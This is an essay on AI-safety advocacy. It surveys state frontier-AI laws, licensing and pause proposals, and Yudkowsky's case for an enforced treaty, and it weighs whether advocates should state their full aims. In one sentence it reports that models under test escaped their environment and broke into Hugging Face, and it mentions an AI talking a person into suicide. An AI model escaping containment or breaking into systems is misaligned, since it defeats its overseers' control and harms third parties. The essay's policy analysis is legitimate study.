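# Openness, Good Intentions and Legitimacy in the Case for Restricting AI

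## What do AI-safety advocates want to restrict, and who would be bound?

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Since 2023 it has also been a political cause. Many people in the field want governments to limit what others may build, sell or run, and their proposals range from requiring developers to publish a safety plan to imprisoning people who build prohibited AI systems. They disagree about how frankly to argue for such limits, and their opponents doubt that they have any right to ask for them. Both disputes are hard to understand without knowing what each proposal would forbid and who would be bound by it.

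### Why some people expect a catastrophe

Developers train a modern AI system, rather than writing it line by line, by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well. Nobody fully understands why the resulting system behaves as it does. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind said, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." The remark is among the insiders' comments that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

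The difficulty matters more as the systems grow more capable. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If AI systems then build better successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to check and could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People might be unable to stop a superintelligence whose aims differed from what its makers intended. Safety advocates also fear that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

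Some of the people who hold these fears work on the systems themselves. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. These are personal judgements, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate. There has been at least one small case of lost control, however. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

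Advocates turn to governments rather than rely on companies to be careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual reason in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all held back. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and somebody else builds the dangerous system anyway. This is an argument for coordination and not yet for law, since the companies could make an agreement among themselves. But without penalties each company would be tempted to cheat, and the agreement would not cover any firm or country that declined to join. It may also be illegal. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, counted antitrust law among the obstacles to a joint slowdown.

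### Restrictions already in law

A restriction is a rule, backed by penalties, that stops people from doing something with AI that they could otherwise do. Restrictions can be ranked by how much people lose under them, from little to a great deal.

The lightest restrictions are duties to publish and report. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) records that California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect the following January. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall only on frontier developers that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how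 they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they do about that risk. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

The large companies must give up some secrecy and keep their own published promises, but they can still build and release anything they could before. Each company sets its own danger thresholds, and no official can refuse a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to it.

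New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies most of this. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. An earlier version had allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. One clause goes further than California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must identify the company, its owners and its contacts. This registration rule already has the form of a licence, although it does not depend on whether the model is safe.

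Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, follows the same template but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The audits begin in 2028, and the auditor must see unredacted versions of what the company has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The companies will no longer be the only judges of their own compliance, though they will still write the standard that the auditor applies.

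All three laws use the 10^26 threshold, which is already becoming a less reliable marker of the most advanced models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less computing than that. A company that has crossed the threshold once remains a frontier developer, but the duty to report on each new model covers only models above the threshold, so a leading model can be exempt from it. California's legislature anticipated this kind of problem and told a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027. The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, which would bind more people.

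### Restrictions that advocates have proposed

Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. The Center for AI Policy (2023), an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a federal authority that would license frontier development and monitor the hardware. It also proposed strict liability, which makes a developer pay for severe harm whether or not it was careless. The group said that its plan would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Critics objected to its definition of frontier AI, which would have included any model that scored 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, or that was trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. One critic replied that nearly every open language model of the previous six months had passed the token threshold. Another found 3,276 versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in a search of Hugging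 Face.

The Center made some concessions. It dropped the data criterion, promised to exempt existing open models, and reworded its claim to say that the rules would cover a few laboratories "and people working with their models". But it defended its broad definition, saying that it covered the models over which the authority would have power, not the ones it would stop, and that clearly harmless models would get a fast track. That distinction is fair from the regulator's point of view, but having to apply at all is already a loss for a hobbyist.

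A commenter in the same thread explained why the problem would get worse. If a training run of 10^27 operations is dangerous with today's algorithms, and better algorithms double what each operation achieves every year, then after ten years a run of about 10^24 operations would be just as dangerous, because 2^10 is about a thousand. A licensing threshold would therefore have to fall to keep covering dangerous models, and it would come to cover universities, small firms and eventually individuals. Kaplan's figures for 2026 suggest that the commenter was right to worry about this.

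Limits on chips would bind even people who build no models. Large training runs need many specialised chips, so an authority that tracks the chips can, in principle, find the runs. Chip makers, data-centre owners and their customers could no longer buy or use computing power in bulk without the state's knowledge. The approach works only if dangerous models need many chips, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, read the Anthropic disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rest on that assumption.

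Limits on open weights are a separate kind of restriction. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run and alter the model privately, and the developer cannot take the weights back. A ban on publishing weights would formally bind the developer, but it would mostly hurt the researchers, small companies and hobbyists who would have downloaded them. Not all advocates of slowing down want such a ban. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

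A pause, or moratorium, is a legal halt to developing AI beyond some level of capability. A conditional pause ends when developers meet a stated test. Companies have discussed a voluntary version. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt "common limits", partly based on how well a raw model predicts text, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on that measure. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, the lawmakers behind the three state laws (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) sought something firmer, calling on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it. They added that this would not replace government action.

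Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026 that would halt work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, deployment would require federal approval. The bill would also permanently prohibit superintelligence, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass. In Cappelletti's summary, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first half of that definition is loose, since much depends on how many abilities a system must exceed.

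The most far-reaching proposal is a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It would bind every company, laboratory and government, including those in countries whose legislatures never agreed to it, and everyone would give up whatever good such a system might have done. A ban also needs some way to deal with countries that refuse, which proposals such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's for a treaty backed by military force are meant to provide.

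### Three public calls

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. It said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", according to the text reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The signatories included Elon Musk and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. On the ladder, the proposal is a temporary pause, voluntary at first and legally required if that failed, and it would have bound the few laboratories able to go beyond GPT-4.

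The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence, of October 22, 2025, goes further. Its one sentence, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon as a signatory. A signatory writing in Asia Times called it a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023, but with two conditions for lifting it, the prohibition could equally be described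 as a very long conditional pause. The sentence also doesn't specify a territory, a penalty or an enforcer, and signatories as different as Prince Harry and Bannon might not have agreed on a text that did.

"Pacing the Frontier", of July 28, 2026, asks for less and comes from closer in. In the text that Mowshowitz reprints, the signatories ask Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI research moves across the whole industry. They want the brake built; they do not ask anyone to press it. The launch-day list, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed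 the letter, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the company had helped shape its language. (Who organised it is a matter of dispute: Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, has an accusation to make.)

The signatories are unusual in asking for the means to restrict their own employers. They are also a minority of staff. One count, which Mowshowitz quotes, puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They disagree about how much restriction they want. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, but a colleague who signs as viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight against a permanent pause. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer on the launch-day list, endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban eight weeks later. Nate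 Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of superintelligence for many years, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and that its phrase about emerging risks let readers think of today's hacking incidents while signatories thought of extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but approved of it because it allowed more people to sign.

### Justified, legitimate, open

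A tenant in a block of flats with wooden balconies might be convinced that barbecues on them will eventually burn the building down, and padlock everybody's grill. If the tenant is right, a ban on barbecues is justified, meaning that good enough reasons support it, whoever imposes it. But the tenant lacks legitimacy, the right to impose a rule on others. The residents' association may have that right, and keeps it even when it votes for a bad rule.

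Now suppose the tenant leaves the padlocks at home and goes to the association's meeting. The tenant wants to ban every open flame in the building, including candles and gas cookers. Open advocacy means publicly stating the full policy one wants, what it would cost and whom it would bind. The alternative is to propose only a survey of fire extinguishers, get it passed, and return next year to propose banning grills.

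The disputes about AI raise the same three questions, with far more at stake. The first is whether advocates should say how far they ultimately hope restrictions will go, or ask only for the next step. The second is whether a sincere wish to prevent a catastrophe helps make a restriction legitimate for the people it binds. The third is how most citizens, who cannot check the technical claims themselves, can tell whether the case put to them is one-sided and whether the person making it is reliable.

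## Is asking for a law the same as asking for force?

A fine works only because the government can do something worse to those who don't pay. If a company broke California's new law and refused to pay the penalty, officials could seize its assets and arrest anyone who got in their way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advocates should admit that laws depend on force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he called for a law to stop AI from growing more capable before it reaches superintelligence. Governments would gather the expensive chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, and allow their use only under international supervision. He wrote that it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that this proposal is not "an invocation of force".

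Yudkowsky published the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Some opponents of AI regulation had argued that anyone who predicts extinction is inciting such attacks. He answers that a law and a firebomb are different kinds of force, and that only a law could prevent the extinction he fears.

### Force that people can predict and avoid

The essay opens with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. People who don't pay get a fine, people who don't pay the fine go to jail, and people who try to escape from jail get shot. Many libertarians conclude that there is no deep moral difference between a tax collector and a robber. Yudkowsky once agreed, and he still thinks a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it. But he argues that people in a well-run state can predict force and avoid it by keeping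 the rules. The force comes from a few sources, such as the country and the city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn, whereas nobody can learn the rules of every possible bandit or bomber.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this makes a law good. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest lives under an unjust law, but at least knows how to stay safe. It doesn't make the lawmaker legitimate either. An occupying army can post clear rules and shoot only the people who break them, and it still has no right to be there. Yudkowsky has found a real difference between law and banditry, and it matters a great deal to anyone trying to plan a life. But a libertarian can accept that difference and still ask who gave the state its authority.

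Two commenters on the essay questioned whether states are the right place to look for predictable force. One cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought the established authority, King Charles I. The commenter considered Parliament's force legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the Crown was violating, and thought its official standing mattered little. The other commenter, who lives in Russia, found it strangely hard to feel any difference between lawful and unlawful violence. The commenter attributed this to Russian laws on fraud and extremism, which are so broad that everybody has broken one of them, so the authorities can punish whomever they like in the name of the law.

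Yudkowsky limited his claim to "high-functioning" states, so the Russian case doesn't refute it. But the case is a problem for a worldwide ban, which would have to be enforced in Russia and other countries where the law works that way. Making some AI research a crime would give officials there another charge to choose from.

How easily people could avoid the ban also depends on what it covers. Yudkowsky expects it to be a light burden for nearly everyone, because few people plan to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by his MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025), would bind many more people. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. It would also bar anyone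 from keeping more than 16 top-grade AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site, and from funding, teaching or publishing research that a new international body had classed as prohibited.

Scher and colleagues include research because better algorithms would otherwise keep forcing the chip limit down until it covered home computers, as with licensing thresholds. The chip rules are reasonably predictable, since anyone can check a number of chips against the limit of sixteen. The research rules are less predictable because the international body could redefine the categories over time. Researchers could ask it for a ruling, but they might not learn that an idea was forbidden until after they had thought of it.

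### Why Yudkowsky expects violence to fail

Critics ask why someone who truly believes that AI will kill everyone wouldn't attack a data centre. Yudkowsky replies that an attack wouldn't work, and he argues this from premises the attacker shares. A superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built next door, so a ban must hold everywhere to work. The people in charge are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close it, Google would appoint somebody else. If one AI company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips.

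Partial success is also worth much less here than in other causes. Blocking one coal-fired power station slightly reduces global warming, but on Yudkowsky's view, shutting down 5% of AI research would save nobody and only slightly delay everyone's death. A violent attack also frightens the public and politicians whose support a treaty needs. Yudkowsky adds that some enthusiasts for faster AI have openly taunted their opponents for not being violent, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected violence to slow AI down.

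The claim that delay is worthless is a weaker part of the argument. One commenter, defending local campaigns rather than violence, pointed out that closing Google's laboratory might gain months in which to pass laws or learn how to control AI. Yudkowsky accepts that there would be some delay. His case against violence therefore rests mostly on the claim that an attack would do political damage, by making a treaty less likely, that outweighs the benefit of a short delay.

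The evidence that violence harms its own cause is moderate. Yudkowsky appeals to statistics on nonviolent movements but doesn't cite any. A commenter who had reviewed the research was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. One of the studies behind those figures, a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, pooled experiments in which people read about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and violent protest had no detectable effect. This suggests that violence doesn't help a cause, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's that it does harm. Another commenter doubted even the weaker claim, because successful violent movements, such as the American revolutionaries, can later justify or hide their violence. Someone replied that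 Yudkowsky had been talking mainly about countries with a functioning police force.

Another charge is that extreme stakes invite extremism. Part of this is a fallacy, as Yudkowsky says, because a belief doesn't become false when somebody could use it to justify a crime. He compares the would-be attacker to the parent of a dying child who starts killing puppies. However certain the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. But a commenter thought the comparison missed how such people reason. The attacker presumably believed that Altman was helping to cause the danger, so a closer parallel would be somebody who bombs nuclear power plants to prevent cancer. Bombing the plants is also wrong and probably futile, but its futility isn't obvious.

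Another commenter asked what people should do when "the Law refuses to act", and whether any moral principle makes violence by private people always wrong. Arguing that violence is futile doesn't settle the second question, because that objection would no longer apply if violence ever did look useful. The worry is a practical one, since one person in the same discussion declared any action legitimate if it really lowers the odds of doom, and another confessed to a taste for bloodshed.

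Yudkowsky has a better answer, though he leaves it out of the essay. When somebody asked on Twitter whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked, he denied having said so and pointed to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that people are so prone to self-serving error that they should distrust their own reasoning whenever it recommends something terrible. That rule is most useful when the stakes look highest, and it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of what a firebomb would achieve. He also thinks that leaders owe their followers a clear request not to be violent, but aren't responsible for every disturbed person who ignores it. Silencing all warnings about AI for fear of such a person would give that person a veto over public debate.

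### Which level of government should decide?

Yudkowsky thinks who should govern a dangerous product depends on whom it can harm. If it endangers only customers who knowingly accept the risk, the strong default is to leave the matter to them and the company. If it can harm bystanders, cities or countries should make their own laws, and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, it needs international negotiations and treaties.

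When an adult pays to talk to an AI companion, the rule leaves both parties alone, which seems right if the customer understands the product. But Yudkowsky mentions elsewhere in the essay that an AI has talked a person into suicide, and it's doubtful that such a user knew the risk. The rule depends heavily on people knowing what they're getting into, which leaves room for warnings and age limits even at this level.

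When a data centre pushes up electricity bills in its neighbourhood, the region should decide whether to allow it. A state can refuse it even if another would accept it for the jobs. Leaving the decision to the region works well here because the people harmed are mostly the people who vote on it, although some of them can move away more easily than others.

A coal-fired power station tests the third level well, because it harms strangers in distant countries and people can see this without believing in superintelligence. The rule correctly leaves it to treaty negotiators, but hardly anyone thinks they should authorise missile strikes on power stations in countries that don't sign. So the rule settles who should decide, but not how much force they may use. To justify that much force over AI, Yudkowsky needs his further premise that superintelligence would kill everyone and leave no chance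 to try again. People who reject the premise will place AI at one of the first two levels. Whether a government may bind them anyway is a problem of public justification, the idea that coercive laws need reasons that those bound by them could reasonably accept.

The rule has already had a small practical effect, if Yudkowsky's account is right. Some people asked him about their proposed national ban on new data centres, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting the chips to countries without similar rules.

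### The sentence about the airstrike

Three years earlier, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (TIME, March 29, 2023), Yudkowsky had first set out what worldwide enforcement might involve. He was responding to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of the week before, and he thought the six-month pause it proposed was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a ceiling on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

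Futurism quoted the airstrike passage accurately, but told readers that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary". Its headline, which survives in a Lifeboat Foundation repost, was *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers* (2023). Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* went further, reporting that he wanted to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued the research. Yudkowsky says the versions about bombing and nuking data centres are fabricated quotations, and he calls the people who spread them liars.

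He is right about the nuclear version. He had proposed a conventional strike that would go ahead even if the other country threatened to respond with nuclear weapons, and Vice turned this into a threat to use nuclear weapons first. The word "bombing" is harder to call a lie, since an airstrike on a data centre is a bombing. The trouble with the headline is that it omits the treaty and the government acting under it, so a reader might picture a man with a truck bomb.

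Yudkowsky himself had helped cause the confusion about nuclear weapons. On a podcast shortly before the TIME article, he had imagined a world in which the United States and China agreed to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He withdrew the remark within weeks and apologised, but a commenter on the 2026 essay still brought it up.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gives several reasons for mentioning airstrikes. Some treaties exist only on paper, and he wanted to make clear that this one would have to be real. He also expected that if he said nothing about enforcement, critics would call him too naive to realise that somebody might have to enforce his treaty. He was explicit, and critics still made things up about what he had said, but anyone can check the published wording.

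Yudkowsky's most important reason is deterrence. Suppose North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre. He would want diplomats to have told it beforehand, in plain words, that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons. He argues that wars often start because one side doesn't understand what will make the other side fight. He suggests that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings himself and took them for weakness.

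A commenter pointed out that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. Ribbentrop had convinced himself that the British were bluffing, and he had the embassy send Hitler translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If so, clearer wording might not have helped, because Hitler also had to believe the threat. A promise to bomb a nuclear-armed country over a computer cluster would face the same problem.

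Scher and colleagues give another reason, perhaps the best one, to state threats of force openly. Treaties often leave such threats implicit, but a treaty that states the power to attack can also limit it. Their Article XII allows a member to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities only when necessary and proportionate. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

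### Countries that never agreed

Article XII applies to any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party". Early readers of the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had already noticed this feature of the plan. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum described the plan as a treaty with teeth, a commenter answered that it went considerably further, because it threatened countries whether or not they had signed. Under a repost of the article, another reader wrote that they knew of no treaty permitting force against a country that had neither signed it nor attacked anyone. The reader added that governments had also feared the spread of nuclear weapons, but had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they thought had a reactor.

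Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The reader thought the strike was the right decision but unlawful. Scher and colleagues add newer examples, including the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes attack to stop a dangerous technology, but not that they have a right to do so.

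The draft bases that right on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The article applies where "an armed attack occurs", and a foreign training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Attempts to extend self-defence to future dangers have seldom been accepted. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes even the American doctrine of preventive self-defence after September 11 as legally contested.

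The target also raises a legal problem. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and people there lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data centre is a lawful target in war only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must presume it is civilian. A data centre where a company trains a superintelligence for profit would be hard to fit into that definition, however dangerous the work. An attack on a site used only for training might, however, disrupt fewer civilian services such as banking.

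One possible reply is that countries outside the treaty already have duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international human rights law requires states to take precautions against threats from AI and to cooperate with one another. If that is correct, a country can't escape all responsibility by refusing to sign. But the article's remedy is a case before a human rights tribunal, and a country's duty to regulate its own companies doesn't entitle other countries to bomb those companies.

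Another reply is that states may use force even if there is no law. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how they could disable a rival's AI project without any treaty, escalating from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and wider hostilities. A published rule with stated limits would make force easier to predict and avoid than it would be in that situation.

Yudkowsky's most basic reply is that a country building a superintelligence puts everybody on Earth at risk without their consent. If the danger is what he says it is, refusing to sign a treaty doesn't give that country the right to impose it on everyone else. This is a strong argument for stopping the builder, but it helps less in settling who may do the stopping and who decides whether the danger is real.

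In 2023, one critic imagined the roles reversed, with China convinced of the danger and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1%, and few Americans would think China had any right to make the demand. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this particular confrontation by making both countries founding members of its Executive Council. The countries still facing the threat would mostly be weaker ones. They could learn the rules and stay safe by obeying them, as Yudkowsky's distinction requires, and the treaty would still allow them medical AI and other specialised uses. But they would have had no part in writing the rules. The Council would also judge afterwards whether a strike had been justified, and its founding members are two of the countries best able to carry one out. The draft allows the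 Council to admit other members "as appropriate and necessary", but doesn't require it to add any before the first strike.

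## Should advocates state their full aims or ask only for what seems achievable?

Yudkowsky published his most alarming proposal in a magazine and has been correcting people's accounts of it ever since. Many people who share his fear of extinction ask for much less. Some think milder restrictions would be better policy. Others would halt AI development immediately if they could, but don't say so because they expect politicians would stop listening. In October 2023, two people who wanted a halt accused this second group of lying, and advocates have argued about openness since then.

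### The charge of lying

The accusers were Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) describes a line of thought they kept hearing from safety researchers, investors and politicians. People who reason this way would like progress to stop towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They think a stop is infeasible, so to be practical they ask for something feasible instead. They believe that admitting the more extreme wish would damage their credibility, because it lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians treat as respectable at a given time. So they say nothing false, but choose carefully which true things to say.

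Leahy and Alfour object that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the speaker intends and however it feels. They say many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped building more powerful systems, and that carrying on brings a more than 10% chance that everyone dies, but few have said so publicly. As a result, they argue, outsiders have a false picture of the field. People often told Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority and that most safety experts saw an acceptable way to keep building.

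Advocates who hide their full aims make it harder for others to be candid. Leahy and Alfour tell people who feel trapped by the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window". Suppose ten advisers privately want a halt, but each asks a senator only for modest rules, for fear of looking like a crank. When an eleventh adviser asks for a halt, the senator reasonably concludes that this one is the crank.

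Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's published promise to test its models for dangerous abilities and to stop scaling them up if its protections aren't good enough. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, had promoted these policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Leahy and Alfour wanted leaders and funders to state their real beliefs about serious matters instead. They accepted that speaking openly would hurt each person at first, but thought everyone would gain if enough people did it together.

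The argument about what advocates lose by being candid is good, and it would hold without the word "lying". But it needs the factual claim to be true, since an adviser who doesn't want a halt misleads nobody by not mentioning one. The evidence offered for that claim is mostly private conversations.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to be believed. Somebody selling a house with a wet cellar lies by saying the cellar is dry. The seller misleads by saying no plumber has ever had to go down there, if that is true only because nobody called one. A seller who answers questions about the roof but never mentions the cellar stays silent. Silence can also be wrong, and in many places the law makes sellers disclose serious defects they know about, because buyers depend on them for that information.

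All three sellers may be liars by Leahy and Alfour's definition. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that the definition is too broad. He takes an iron supplement once a week, and people he hasn't told will wrongly assume that he doesn't, but he is hardly deceiving them. He cited the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that listeners expect speakers to supply whatever the conversation requires. On that view, silence misleads when the audience would have expected the speaker to mention the missing fact. Filan wasn't sure that his own wish for a slowdown was such a fact, and he thought the post didn't make clear who had a duty to speak.

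Others objected to the label. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called it an example of the "noncentral fallacy", which means applying a word to an act much less bad than the word's typical examples, so that people judge the act as harshly as those examples. Eric Neyman, who disclosed that he worked at ARC with Christiano, agreed that most people wouldn't call this kind of concealment lying. He added that an accusation of bad faith needs very strong evidence because it makes discussion almost impossible. Once people treat an opponent's words as a calculated move, they can't take anything the opponent says at face value.

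A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Leahy and Alfour's post compared the people it accused to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That isn't dishonest unless the campaigner elsewhere denies wanting $20. Greenblatt similarly argued that people can campaign for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better still.

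These comparisons apply well to advocates who hold back the full policy they want, but less well to those who hold back the fear behind it. Everybody knows why people want higher wages, and can guess that someone asking for $15 would welcome $20. But a senator who hears a witness ask for safety reports may not know that the witness expects human extinction. Greenblatt partly conceded this, noting that there was probably less common knowledge in the AI case.

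*Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, an essay about charities in the effective altruism movement, lends some support to Leahy and Alfour's view that good intentions don't excuse a misleading message. It argues that outsiders can judge an organisation's public statements by the distortions they produce, without knowing whether anyone planned to deceive. But this doesn't justify assuming a selfish motive, and Leahy and Alfour had also accused people of lying "for personal gain", by which they meant influence. Joe Collman, another commenter, pointed out that someone may seek influence to make the future better for everyone, and that few people would call this personal gain. Alfour replied that he could have been clearer.

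Alfour said much the same about the whole post in *epistemic range of motion and lesswrong moderation*, a later conversation with habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong. He admitted he could have expressed the point better but felt he had to start somewhere. When the post appeared, habryka had likewise preferred a clumsy version to none, as he saw almost nobody else making these points.

### What the accused actually wanted

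Leahy and Alfour had singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence". He replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this would be costly and politically hard.

Christiano's own post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), supports this. It says that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered some computing hardware could reduce the risk significantly more than the measures he was promoting. He thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He also thought that a pause on large training runs in the West alone might do harm, because chips would pile up in the meantime and work would move to countries with laxer rules. He wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. But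 he expected clear warning signs before a catastrophe, and so thought that a very good scaling policy might cut the risk tenfold. One reader of the post called that figure wild.

So Christiano did think that a world united against the danger should pause, and he said so in public, which refutes the charge that he concealed his view. ARC can still be faulted, less seriously, for promoting its policies much more loudly than its leader's view that something else would be safer. Greenblatt first defended ARC's phrase about a pragmatic middle ground by saying it doesn't imply that there is nothing better. Collman replied that the wording suggests a pause isn't worth discussing. Greenblatt then said only that it doesn't *strongly* imply this, and agreed that ARC should have said its conclusion wasn't obvious.

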